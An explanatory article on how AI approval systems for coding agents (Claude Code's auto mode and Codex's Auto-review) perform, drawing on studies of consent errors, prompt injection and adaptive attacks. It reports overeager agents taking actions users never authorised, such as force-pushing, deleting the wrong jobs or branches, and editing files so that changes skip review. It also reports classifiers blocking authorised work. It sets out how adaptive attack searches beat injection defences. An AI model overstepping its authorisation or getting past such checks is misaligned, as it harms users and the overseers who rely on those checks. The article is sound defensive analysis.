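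In March, a run with no user present ended when it reached that limit. Anthropic says the agent now keeps working, though the blocked action still doesn't run. This is more convenient for long unattended jobs, but it weakens what Anthropic had described as a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing for an outcome the user would not want. Each new attempt that needs review still has to pass the classifier.

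Subagents need extra checks because their instructions come from the main agent instead of the user, so a classifier that looked only at the subagent would classify every task as authorised. The classifier reviews the task before the subagent starts, while it can still compare the task with the user's original request. It reviews the subagent's actions under the usual rules, then checks the subagent's work and final report in case something the subagent read misled it. If that last review finds a problem, the main agent still gets the report, with a warning attached.

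### Changes since March

Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a two-week pilot in which Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered data leaks, threats to safety and many other kinds of failure.

Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project. Apollo then tested the improved classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. It now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and held-out attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

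Because the test included held-out attacks, the result is better evidence than a retest on known cases. It suggests that Anthropic didn't just patch the examples it had been shown. But the 7% also covers the attacks Anthropic used to make improvements, so the rate for new ones may be somewhat higher. Anthropic cautions that the figure doesn't describe ordinary use, because Apollo designed these attacks to find weaknesses.

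Much of the added information concerns where data is going. Before the agent pushes code to a repository, the classifier now considers whether that repository is public, private or trusted, which it may have to infer. According to Anthropic, it treats a repository as private unless the host and name, or evidence in the part of the conversation it reads, indicate otherwise. It doesn't have to infer whether there are unsaved changes, because the harness checks for them before a command that could discard them and passes the result to the classifier.

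Another addition is the *hard denial*, a rule that the user's approval cannot override. Anthropic gives this order of precedence:

1. Hard denials block the action whatever the user has said. The built-in one covers sending code or secrets to outsiders.
2. Soft denials block other risky actions unless an exception or the user's request clears them.
3. Exceptions permit particular actions that a soft denial would otherwise block.
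4. A specific request from the user clears any remaining soft denial. "Clean up the repo" does not authorise overwriting the project's shared history, but a request to force-push a named branch does.

A hard denial is still a sentence that the classifier interprets, so it does nothing if the classifier fails to recognise an action as a leak. For a firmer guarantee, Anthropic recommends permission rules that fixed code applies before the classifier runs. Neither the classifier nor the user's request can override those rules. Anthropic gives similar advice about restrictions typed into the conversation, such as "don't push until I review". The classifier enforces these, but they can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space.

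By default, Claude Code now uses fixed code to detect when the agent tries to delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory. In September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier still decided whether to allow these deletions. In a terminal, the user now has two minutes to approve one before Claude Code refuses it. The fixed code can miss some commands, but nothing in the conversation can make it allow a deletion it has recognised.

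### How Auto-review works in Codex

OpenAI's Codex runs in a sandbox that limits what it can do, and separate rules determine when it must ask for approval. In the usual setup, the agent can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands there, but it has no network access. It needs approval only for actions outside these limits.

With Auto-review on, these requests go to a reviewer agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the main kinds: commands that need to run outside the sandbox, blocked network requests, edits outside the permitted folders, outside tools that require approval, and visits to new websites. Auto-review only changes who answers the requests and doesn't enlarge the sandbox.

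Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three, it stopped and asked the user. In manual mode, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. The proportions depend heavily on the work and on how the user has set up the sandbox.

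The reviewer receives a shortened transcript with the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact action awaiting approval. It doesn't get the agent's hidden reasoning. It can do its own read-only lookups, though OpenAI notes that it rarely does.

Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer with GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. Converted to the error rates used here, their results were:

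| Test | Error measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real requests to leave the sandbox | False-block rate | 0.9% |
| All actions in internal use | False-block rate | 0.07% |
| Synthetic overeager actions | Miss rate | 9.7% |
| Synthetic prompt injections | Miss rate | 0.7% |
| The hard version of MonitoringBench, a test of complete agent runs | Miss rate | 3.9% |

The injection figure covers attempts to run an attacker's code, leak secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues included attacks that delete or alter data, the miss rate rose to 9.8%. They say that the reviewer mostly allowed these actions because they were not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. In MonitoringBench, the reviewer got credit if it would have refused any action in a run, which is a lower standard than refusing the harmful one.

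Trębacz and colleagues calculated the false-block rates by comparing the reviewer's decisions with requests that users had approved. This treats every approval as correct. But as they point out, some users approve requests without understanding them, so a few of the "false" blocks may have been right.

These results don't show which company has the better approver. Anthropic's 17% comes from real overeager actions and OpenAI's 9.7% from synthetic ones, and the two companies may define "overeager" differently. The false-block rates are also hard to compare because OpenAI gives separate rates for the requests it reviewed and for all actions, while Anthropic gives one rate for tool calls without saying how many skipped the classifier.

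OpenAI says Auto-review is "not a deterministic security guarantee". During testing, people and automated attackers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues are working on fixes, but they don't expect this kind of system ever to provide such a guarantee. They also warn against relying on it to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

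The published results may not describe the current reviewer. On 5 August, OpenAI released what it called safer Auto-review defaults for models with strong hacking abilities (Vaughan, 2026, *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem*). It also deprecated GPT-5.4 from 31 August for people who sign in to Codex with a ChatGPT account (Vaughan, 2026, *When Policies Change Probabilities*). Anthropic's March figures are also dated, since the classifier now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default.

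### Where the designs differ

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the approver receives | User's messages, project instructions and tool calls other than read-only lookups | User's messages, agent's visible messages, relevant tool calls and their results |
| What the harness leaves out | Agent's prose and tool results | Agent's hidden reasoning |
| What never reaches the approver | Most reads, ordinary edits in the project and actions that fixed rules settle | Actions that the sandbox or a user's rule already permits |
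| After a refusal | The agent gets a reason and looks for a safer way | The agent gets a reason and must find a safer way or ask the user |
| After repeated refusals | At 3 in a row or 20 in a session, the user gets prompts again | At 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn, the turn stops |

The most important difference for prompt injection is that OpenAI's reviewer reads tool results and Anthropic's classifier does not. If Anthropic's classifier had to approve the office assistant's email to Bob, it would get the user's request and the recipient's address, but not the notes that the address came from. It could not distinguish Bob's real address from the stranger's. If it blocked every address that the user hadn't typed, it would block the legitimate email too.

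OpenAI's reviewer might also get the notes. It could then confirm that the address came from the notes and perhaps detect that the correction looked odd. But it would also read the stranger's text, and might be misled by it for the same reasons the assistant was. In an outside test of 720 injection attempts, auto mode did better than Auto-review, but the two systems also used different underlying models, so the result doesn't show which input is safer.

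The designs also differ in which actions they leave unreviewed. In Codex, the sandbox limits the damage from an action that skips review, but a command that deletes unsaved work in the project folder could run without review because it stays inside the sandbox. Claude Code sends many such commands to the classifier, but its sandbox is a separate feature that users can combine with auto mode. Without the sandbox, a command that the classifier wrongly allows has the same access as the user. Codex has a similar weakness because commands run outside the sandbox once the reviewer approves them.

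Users can sometimes overrule a refusal. In Claude Code, they can approve a blocked action from a list of recent refusals, or name it specifically in a message if no hard denial applies. In Codex, they can select the exact action to retry once. OpenAI then tells the reviewer about the approval, but the reviewer can still refuse if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of block.

### Which setting users get by default

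Anthropic announced auto mode on 24 March as a preview for Team customers (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and made it available to everyone on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the individual and Team plans. Anthropic justified this change partly with a study in which auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than paid human testers did.

At first, Enterprise customers and people who used Claude Code through the API or a cloud provider still started in Manual mode, where the user approves most actions. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions have started in auto mode on every plan and provider, in both the terminal and the VS Code editor. Judging by the version numbers in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026), this change came between 26 August and 12 November.

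Organisations can turn auto mode off, and those that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, start in Manual mode. Unattended runs from scripts also start in Manual mode unless a developer chooses another. Because these runs have no user to ask, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged approval in advance. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week, starting with the individual and Team plans.

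Codex users still had to opt in to Auto-review as of September 2026. OpenAI advised starting with the setting that asks the user for approval, and the desktop app did not show Auto-review in its permissions menu until the user enabled it. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an option, added to the command-line version in August, that lets users turn on Auto-review without editing the configuration file.

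## What an approving model gets wrong

An approver model has to work out what a proposed action will do, how bad that would be, and whether this user authorised it. It can get the first two right and still approve something the user never agreed to.

The effect of the office assistant's email to Bob is clear because the tool call names a file and an address. The severity depends on what the file contains. Consent is harder to establish, because the user authorised an email to Bob and the approver has to decide whether that covers this address.

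Vendors let a user's consent outweigh an action's severity. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the Codex reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorisation. Claude Code works similarly, apart from its hard denials. When Anthropic reviewed real sessions this summer, it graded an action's severity and how explicitly the user had asked for it on separate scales from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0 for severity, and deleting rows from a production database scores 7.

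This arrangement is sensible, since users sometimes want to delete a database. But an approver that overestimates consent can then approve an action it has correctly rated as dangerous.

### Related requests mistaken for consent

In the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier usually treated something the user had said as permission for an action it didn't cover. In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites a branch's history. The classifier took the request as permission, although it didn't mention force-pushing. In another, the user had approved one similar action earlier, and the classifier applied that approval to the new one.

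The classifier is already instructed to distinguish actions the user authorised from those only related to the user's goal, and to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order. Anthropic tried rewording these instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Presumably the stricter versions blocked too many actions that users had asked for.

The evidence is thin, with only about nine misses. The sample is also biased towards this kind of error. Overeager agents take the user's goal too far, so there is nearly always a related request for the classifier to mistake for consent. Misses on prompt injections might have other causes.

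### The same action with and without permission

An approver can learn that force-pushing is dangerous, because that is true in almost every session, but it can't learn in the same way whether the user has agreed to it, because that changes from one session to the next. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that isolates the question of whether the user has agreed.

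The test consists of fifty scenarios, each with one fixed operation, such as refunding a set amount to a particular person. Each scenario has four versions that differ only in the evidence of permission. In one, the employee has an active delegation to issue refunds, and in another, a manager has revoked it. Two versions permit the operation and two forbid it, so a model that always approves or always blocks gets half of them right. Three security specialists labelled all 200 versions independently and agreed on 186 before discussing the rest.

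Jing and colleagues tested eight approvers on 160 of these cases. The two that made no errors were Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, and gpt-oss-safeguard, an open OpenAI model that checks text against a developer's policy. Three others allowed 6 to 17 of the 80 forbidden operations and blocked 8 to 15 of the 80 permitted ones. Nemotron allowed 58 forbidden operations. Qwen3Guard, which checks for harmful content rather than permission, allowed 72 and was right 55% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% it would have scored by always approving.

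A harder set contained 1,215 requests from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two programs that use formal rules to decide access requests. The programs' decisions served as the correct answers.

| Model | Correct | Forbidden requests approved (of 448) | Permitted requests not approved (of 767) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.1% | 1 | 10 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 84.2% | 12 | 179 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4% | 261 | 111 |

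The errors often involved indirect permission. Qwen3.5-27B's one wrong approval let someone view a folder because they owned a document inside it. One of gpt-oss-safeguard's wrong denials kept an employee from seeing an expense she had submitted.

Qwen3.5-27B's results are good evidence that a language model can judge consent. However, every case gave the model a written policy and explicit evidence of who had permission, while a coding agent's approver may have only a remark such as "Clean up the PR". When rules are formal enough for OpenFGA or Cedar to apply, a product can use those programs instead of a model.

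The study also found that a bad approver can look safe if only its miss rate is reported. Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B for its decisions in two output formats. In the initial run, neither format let any forbidden operation through, so both had a miss rate of zero, but one allowed 71 of the 80 permitted operations and the other only ten. With the worse format, most of the model's answers were unreadable, and the software blocked the operation whenever it couldn't read an answer.

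Requiring two models to approve each request helped only in some combinations. Adding Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.5-9B removed 260 of the 261 wrong approvals and lost only eight correct ones. Adding gpt-oss-safeguard to Qwen3.5-27B removed Qwen3.5-27B's only wrong approval but rejected 171 more permitted requests.

Some approvers were also inconsistent. When Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B three times for direct decisions on the same cases, it allowed three forbidden operations in one run, none in another and fourteen in the last.

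### Ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts in April 2026, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompts asked an agent to cancel computing jobs, delete old stored files, delete code branches or restart services. They varied in how precisely they named the target, how many things the task affected, and whether the system was low-risk or high-risk.

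For each prompt, Ji and colleagues listed in advance what the agent could change and what it had to leave alone. For example, two jobs might have names that differ by one letter, but only one is part of the task. Of the agent's 253 actions that changed something, 142 went beyond what the user had authorised.

| Unauthorised actions | Number | Allowed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| File edits that skipped the classifier | 51 | 51 | 100% |
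| Actions that the classifier judged | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
| All | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |

The 81% is a share of unauthorised actions, not of the 128 prompts. The classifier also blocked 31.9% of the authorised actions that reached it.

The classifier didn't check the edits because auto mode allows ordinary edits inside the project folder. In these tests, the agent often couldn't find the command it needed, so it changed the project file that recorded the jobs or stored objects. It wasn't trying to evade review. Ji and colleagues point out that version control, which Anthropic relies on as the safeguard for such edits, is less useful when an edit changes a running system during an automated session.

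How much this matters outside the test depends on the project. Ji and colleagues put the files that controlled their simulated systems inside the project folder, so the systems could be changed without review. Some real projects also keep such settings there, but a separate command usually has to apply them, and the classifier could review that command.

The 70.3% figure is a better measure of the classifier's judgement. Auto mode missed 53.1% of the unauthorised actions in the job cancellation task, even though that task closely resembles Anthropic's own "cancel my job" example.

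Ji and colleagues suspect that the classifier responds to the size of an action instead of checking whether the user authorised the target. It rarely blocked commands that deleted a single wrong branch, but blocked those that deleted several more often. The overall miss rate fell from 94.4% for the narrowest tasks to 77.6% for the broadest, but part of that fall comes from the mix of tasks, and there was no steady trend within job cancellation.

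Severity had a similar effect. The miss rate fell from 88.1% in low-risk systems to 74.7% in high-risk ones, but the false-block rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Auto mode often refused to restart production services when the user had asked it to. It seems to have become more cautious about everything when the stakes were higher, without getting much better at telling which actions it had permission to take.

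As Ji and colleagues note, these results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic's cases came from real sessions, while Ji and colleagues wrote prompts to make authorisation hard to judge. Neither figure gives the miss rate for ordinary use. Ji and colleagues also ran each prompt only once and used a Claude model to label the actions. Its labels mostly agreed with a human's on a sample of 50. Anthropic has since changed the classifier's model and given it more information, so its miss rate on these prompts may be different. Most edits inside the project still skip the classifier.

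### Commands that hide their effects

An approver can misjudge what a command will do, as well as whether there was consent for it. For example, "make clean" runs whatever cleaning steps a project's Makefile contains. It might delete temporary build files in one project and the source code in another. An approver that reads only the command can't tell which it will delete.

Anthropic's instruction to judge what the code would do solves this problem when the agent wrote the script itself, because the script's contents appear in an earlier tool call. It helps less with a script that was already in the repository, because its contents would appear only in tool results, which the classifier doesn't receive.

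Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe an approver called Caper that runs the command first and judges the result:

1. Caper saves a snapshot of the container, an isolated environment with no network access in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there and records what happens, without yet giving the output to the agent.
3. It reduces the record to a short report of changed files, attempted connections, output and any reading of passwords or keys.
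4. A language model compares the report with the user's task.
5. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

In one test, the agent's task was to run a database migration, but the migration command also deleted three tables. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the model blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

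Wu and colleagues used two sets of tasks. SABER has 682 programming tasks in which the obvious way to do the job causes harm. YoloFS-Ext, which they built, has 102 tasks in which a project's tool secretly damages a file. Each has a harmless version with the same request and command, where only the tool's code is different.

| Approver | Harm on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | Harmless twins blocked |
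|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| CARE (mainly fixed rules) | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0% |
| YoloFS (the agent reviews its own changes) | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper in place of auto mode's classifier | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

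The approvers that judged only text prevented little of the harm on SABER. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as the classifier and a GLM model as the agent, so the auto mode figures don't describe Anthropic's product as sold. Caper used the same two models, which makes the comparison between the designs fairer.

When Caper's own model was given only the conversation and the command, 17.6% of the dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks ended in harm, and the model blocked 61.8% of their harmless counterparts. When it first predicted the effects from the command and the files it referred to, harm fell to 3.9%, but false blocks did not fall. When it was given the observed effects instead, harm was 7.8% and false blocks fell to 1.0%. So a cautious approver can prevent hidden damage without observing a command's effects, but only by blocking a lot of harmless work.

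Consent is easy to judge in YoloFS-Ext once the effect is known, because nobody asked for the damaged file to be deleted or overwritten. That probably explains why Caper did even better there when it received only the command and the report, without the conversation (1.0% harm and no false blocks). SABER's tasks are more varied, and replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper made a smaller difference there. Caper also blocked nearly a quarter of all commands on SABER. Agents using it completed 48.6% of those tasks safely, compared with 57.4% without an approver, although they caused less harm and declined more tasks.

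Caper runs commands early, in a sandbox, but it can't undo an email or a change to a remote server. It therefore has to block network access during the trial, and some commands won't work without a network. It also covers only shell commands. Wu and colleagues warn that a program could detect the sandbox and delay any harm until after the trial, and they didn't test Caper against attackers who had adapted to it.

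They didn't test OpenAI's Auto-review because most of the harms would have happened inside Codex's sandbox, where it doesn't review commands.

### Harmless steps that add up

An approver that knows a command's full effect can still go wrong if it judges the command in isolation. Suppose an agent copies customer records into a project folder and later publishes the folder as a website. Copying files and publishing a site are both ordinary tasks. The approver has to connect them to detect the leak, and the copy may be hundreds of actions back in the session.

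Approvers receive some of the session's history, so they could make this connection, but there is little evidence on how often they do. Jing and colleagues tested single decisions, and Wu and colleagues name split-up attacks as a weakness they didn't test. OpenAI's test on complete runs comes closer, but its lenient scoring doesn't show whether the reviewer caught the harmful step.

An approval can also become wrong after it is given. In *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026), a test system approved a deployment file that runs a script, which reads a separate permissions file. Someone then edited the permissions file. The system checked that the deployment file had not changed, then ran the deployment, which now granted administrator rights. In another test, a one-line edit reduced the number of human approvals required for high-risk actions from one to zero, and a check on a single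 approved file accepted that too. The remedy in the deployment test was to record all three files at approval and refuse to run if any had changed.

A model that approves a deployment command may not know that the permissions file has changed. If the agent edited the file, the edit should be in the history that the approver receives. If a colleague or another program edited it, the approver may have no record of the change.

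Refusing an action doesn't always prevent its effect. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, tested the built-in protections of six coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. In some cases, a restriction on one tool or command left the forbidden operation reachable through another. They recommend testing every route to a protected operation. An approver's accuracy on the commands it receives doesn't show whether other routes are open. In Ji and colleagues' test, for instance, a classifier that blocked every unauthorised command would still have let the agent change the job list by editing the file.

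## Why a low error rate does not stop an attacker

The miss rates that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their approvers are averages over sets of test cases. An average is the right measure for accidents, such as an agent misunderstanding "clean up the repo", because the agent isn't trying to get past the approver. If the test cases resemble ordinary work, the approver should miss about the same share of accidents in practice. An attacker, however, searches for a command the approver will miss and needs to find only one.

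### Average and worst case

Suppose a check misses 1% of the attacks in a test. It might have a 1% chance of missing any given attack, or it might always miss the same 1% of attacks and catch the rest. Both checks get the same score, but an attacker who finds an attack that the second check always misses will succeed every time.

Let m(x) be the chance that the check misses attack x. The test estimates the average of m over some collection of attacks D. A determined attacker cares about the highest value of m among all the texts A that they could write:

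average case = E[ m(x) ], with x drawn from D

worst case = max m(x), with x anywhere in A

Nobody can calculate the worst case, because there are too many possible texts to test. Researchers can only search for it with *adaptive attacks*, which they design or adjust to beat the particular defence. The true worst case is at least as bad as the worst attack they find, and a longer search may find a worse one.

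### Repeated attempts

Even an attacker who learns nothing from failure can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, P is about 10% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100. Reducing p to 0.1% lowers P to about 10% after 100 attempts, but it reaches 63% again after 1,000. For the office assistant, each edit to the shared notes could be an attempt, and the stranger can keep editing them.

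Real attempts are not independent. A model tends to respond similarly each time it reads the same text, so sending a failed attack 100 times is less likely to succeed than the formula predicts. On some tasks, every attack may fail. But an attacker who can see the agent's response can revise the text, so later attempts have a better chance than earlier ones.

Both effects appear in *BrowseSafe++* (2026), which tests prompt injection against agents that browse the web. It uses 1,024 tasks, each with an injection already written, and makes up to 64 attempts per task, starting with the original text and then adapting it. The middle column below shows the success rate the formula would predict from the original rate if the 64 attempts were independent.

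| Model | Original injection | Predicted for 64 independent attempts | Actual result after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 92.87% |

Adapting the text worked much better than the formula predicts against GPT-5.5 and Haiku 4.5, and much worse than it predicts against Sonnet 5, presumably because every version failed on many tasks. The models' ranking on the original injections was also misleading. GPT-5.5 looked the safest of the four, but with adapted text it failed on more than twice as many tasks as Sonnet 5.

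The final rates were lower, at 7.9% for Sonnet 5 and 28.5% for GPT-5.5, when the attack had to change something in the application, not just the agent's answer. These attacks are the closest to redirecting Bob's document, so Sonnet 5's result is encouraging. In *IterInject* (2026), a similar test on four other models, the starting texts alone accounted for only 19 of the 635 successful attacks.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

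The best-known study of this problem is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The group attacked twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The twelve included spotlighting, StruQ, MELON and four detectors, as well as two defences that deal only with jailbreaks.

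Their attacks all follow the same loop. The attacker proposes a text, scores how close it came to working, keeps the most promising attempts and revises them. The loop can run in four ways:

- Software calculates which changes to the text would push the model towards the attacker's goal. This usually requires access to the model's internals.
- A language model writes the attacks, and reinforcement learning trains it on the results.
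- A language model rewrites the best earlier attempts, without further training.
- People write and revise the attacks themselves.

Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence with the method they thought most likely to work, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

They ran many of these tests on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent uses simulated tools for tasks such as handling messages and booking travel. Each case combines a user's task with an attacker's task, and places an injection in a tool result. When the agent stops, software checks whether it carried out the attacker's task. AgentDojo comes with fixed attack wordings, and developers soon built defences that beat them. Nasr and colleagues used 80 of its cases and allowed their search up to 800 attempts at each. Some of their results:

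| Defence | Model | Success of fixed attack | Success after search | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Spotlighting | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| PIGuard (a detector) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% | 20 |

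The last column covers only the cases in which the search succeeded. GPT-5 Mini's results show that a fixed test can be very misleading. Without any added defence, the model resisted every fixed attack, but the search succeeded against it in three cases out of four.

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and 40 challenges. Most submissions failed, and in one challenge only 0.2% succeeded against GPT-5 Mini. But the researchers report that participants beat every challenge. On 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the participants as a group succeeded on all 29 and the search on 69%.

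The test conditions favoured the attackers. For example, the search received each detector's confidence score, and an attack counted as a success even if the agent never finished the user's task. Security researchers usually assume that an attacker knows how a defence works, but an outsider attacking a real product may get less feedback. The study also didn't test an approver like those in Claude Code or Codex. Spotlighting may have helped GPT-5 Mini, since the attack success rate fell from 75% to 47%, but results varied a lot between runs.

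### Newer models and stronger attackers

Models have improved since then. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent Gemini models and some Claude models fail on less than 1% of attacks taken from a large human competition.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes that competition, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

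For each model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants did not seem to be running out of attacks that worked. At 0.5% per attempt, the formula gives a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. This estimate is rough because the rate combines easy and hard scenarios and participants of very different skill. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack, so Dziemian and colleagues consider the rates an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn.

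Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then built an attacker to find out whether newer models had solved the problem. The attacker is a group of AI agents that share notes and their best attempts as they revise an injection. In each of 100 scenarios, it tried to get the model to make a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request. Because the call is harmless, a model cannot pass just by recognising a dangerous action, so the test shows whether it obeys untrusted text.

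The strongest versions of this attacker succeeded against even the most robust models tested, and every model's resistance dropped significantly when the attacker was more capable. A robustness score will therefore soon be out of date, because attackers will have better models next year. However, the results don't show how often real harm would occur, because a model that makes a harmless call might refuse a dangerous one, and the researchers had switched off the protections that Google puts around Gemini.

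A test can also stop too early. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried for 500 rounds to make models reveal protected information. The strongest defences that relied on a model held for 247 to 277 rounds and then collapsed. Researchers who stopped at 200 rounds would have missed this.

### No successes in 720 attempts

The strongest evidence that auto mode resists prompt injection is a test in which no attack succeeded. Trajectory Labs, an outside company hired by Anthropic, ran 72 scenarios ten times each in July 2026, and Anthropic did not have access to the scenarios. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as a leak of private data or financial fraud.

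| Model and setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with full access | 19.03% |

Most of the gap between the two products comes from the models. The Claude models resisted almost every attack without auto mode, so auto mode had almost nothing to catch. If the 0.09% covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto-review had many more attacks to catch, and the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was 69% lower with it on. The test therefore gives better evidence that an approver helps in Codex than in Claude Code, even though Claude Code scored better.

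Zero successes in 720 attempts does not mean that the true rate is zero. If each attempt had a chance p of success, 720 independent attempts would all fail with probability (1 − p)^720. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/720) ≈ 0.4%

But the 720 attempts were ten repetitions of 72 scenarios. If a scenario always turns out the same way, the repetitions add no information, and there are really only 72 observations:

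p = 1 − 0.05^(1/72) ≈ 4%

Models vary somewhat from run to run, so the appropriate bound probably lies between these two. The bound also applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. Trajectory Labs' attacks had been optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model outside the comparison, and nobody revised them against auto mode or Auto-review. The test therefore measures how well attacks written for one model carry over to others. It doesn't include the search that made the attacks in Nasr and colleagues' study succeed.

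It is unclear which company this favoured. Attacks written for one Claude model might work better on its successors than on an OpenAI model, or Anthropic might have since fixed the weaknesses they exploit. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns of a similar problem in another injection test, in which the security company Gray Swan used an attacker trained against Claude models. Anthropic also notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out, which could change the comparison.

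The software developer Willison (2026) responded that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation. According to *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026), the security researcher Johann Rehberger targeted Opus 5 in auto mode later that month and got his own code to run in up to 80% of attempts. He tried each version of the attack only five times, and it worked three or four times.

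Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed. Crosley recounts in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the company closed Rehberger's report as "Informative". It described auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and said it doesn't expect the classifier to catch a determined attack made up of individually harmless steps. For a real boundary, Anthropic pointed to operating-system isolation and limits on network access.

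That is a reasonable account of what a classifier can do, but it is a much weaker claim than a headline figure of zero suggests. Rehberger considered the two messages inconsistent. Crosley thinks both can be true, and the statistics support him, because the 72 scenarios did not include an attack like Rehberger's. Willison agreed with a reader that Rehberger's attack wasn't even a classic prompt injection, since the model never followed instructions from the attacker.

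### One model in many installations

Many thousands of installations of a coding agent may use the same model with much the same instructions, so an attack that works on one has a good chance of working on others. A copied attack may still fail because the user's request and the project vary. A company's employees differ much more in what fools them, so a fraudulent email that works on one may fail on the next.

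Suppose an attacker sends one injection to 10,000 installations, and the average miss rate is 1%. If the installations fail independently, about 100 will be compromised, and almost never more than 130. If they all share the same blind spots, there is a 99% chance that none will be compromised and a 1% chance that all of them will. The expected number of compromised installations is 100 in both cases. But when the blind spots are shared, the attacker can test injections on a private copy of the product until one works, then use it to compromise all 10,000.

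Attacks also transfer between models. Dziemian and colleagues found general strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several model families. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a single proof of concept that worked against both Claude Code in auto mode and Codex with Auto-review.

In *BrowseSafe++*, attacks succeeded against all seven models on 27.7% of tasks, even though the researchers adapted the attacks to each model separately. If the models had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that this would have happened on at most about 13% of tasks. The overlap may come from similar training or from some tasks being easier to attack. Either way, adding a second model as a backup gives less protection than it would if the models failed independently.

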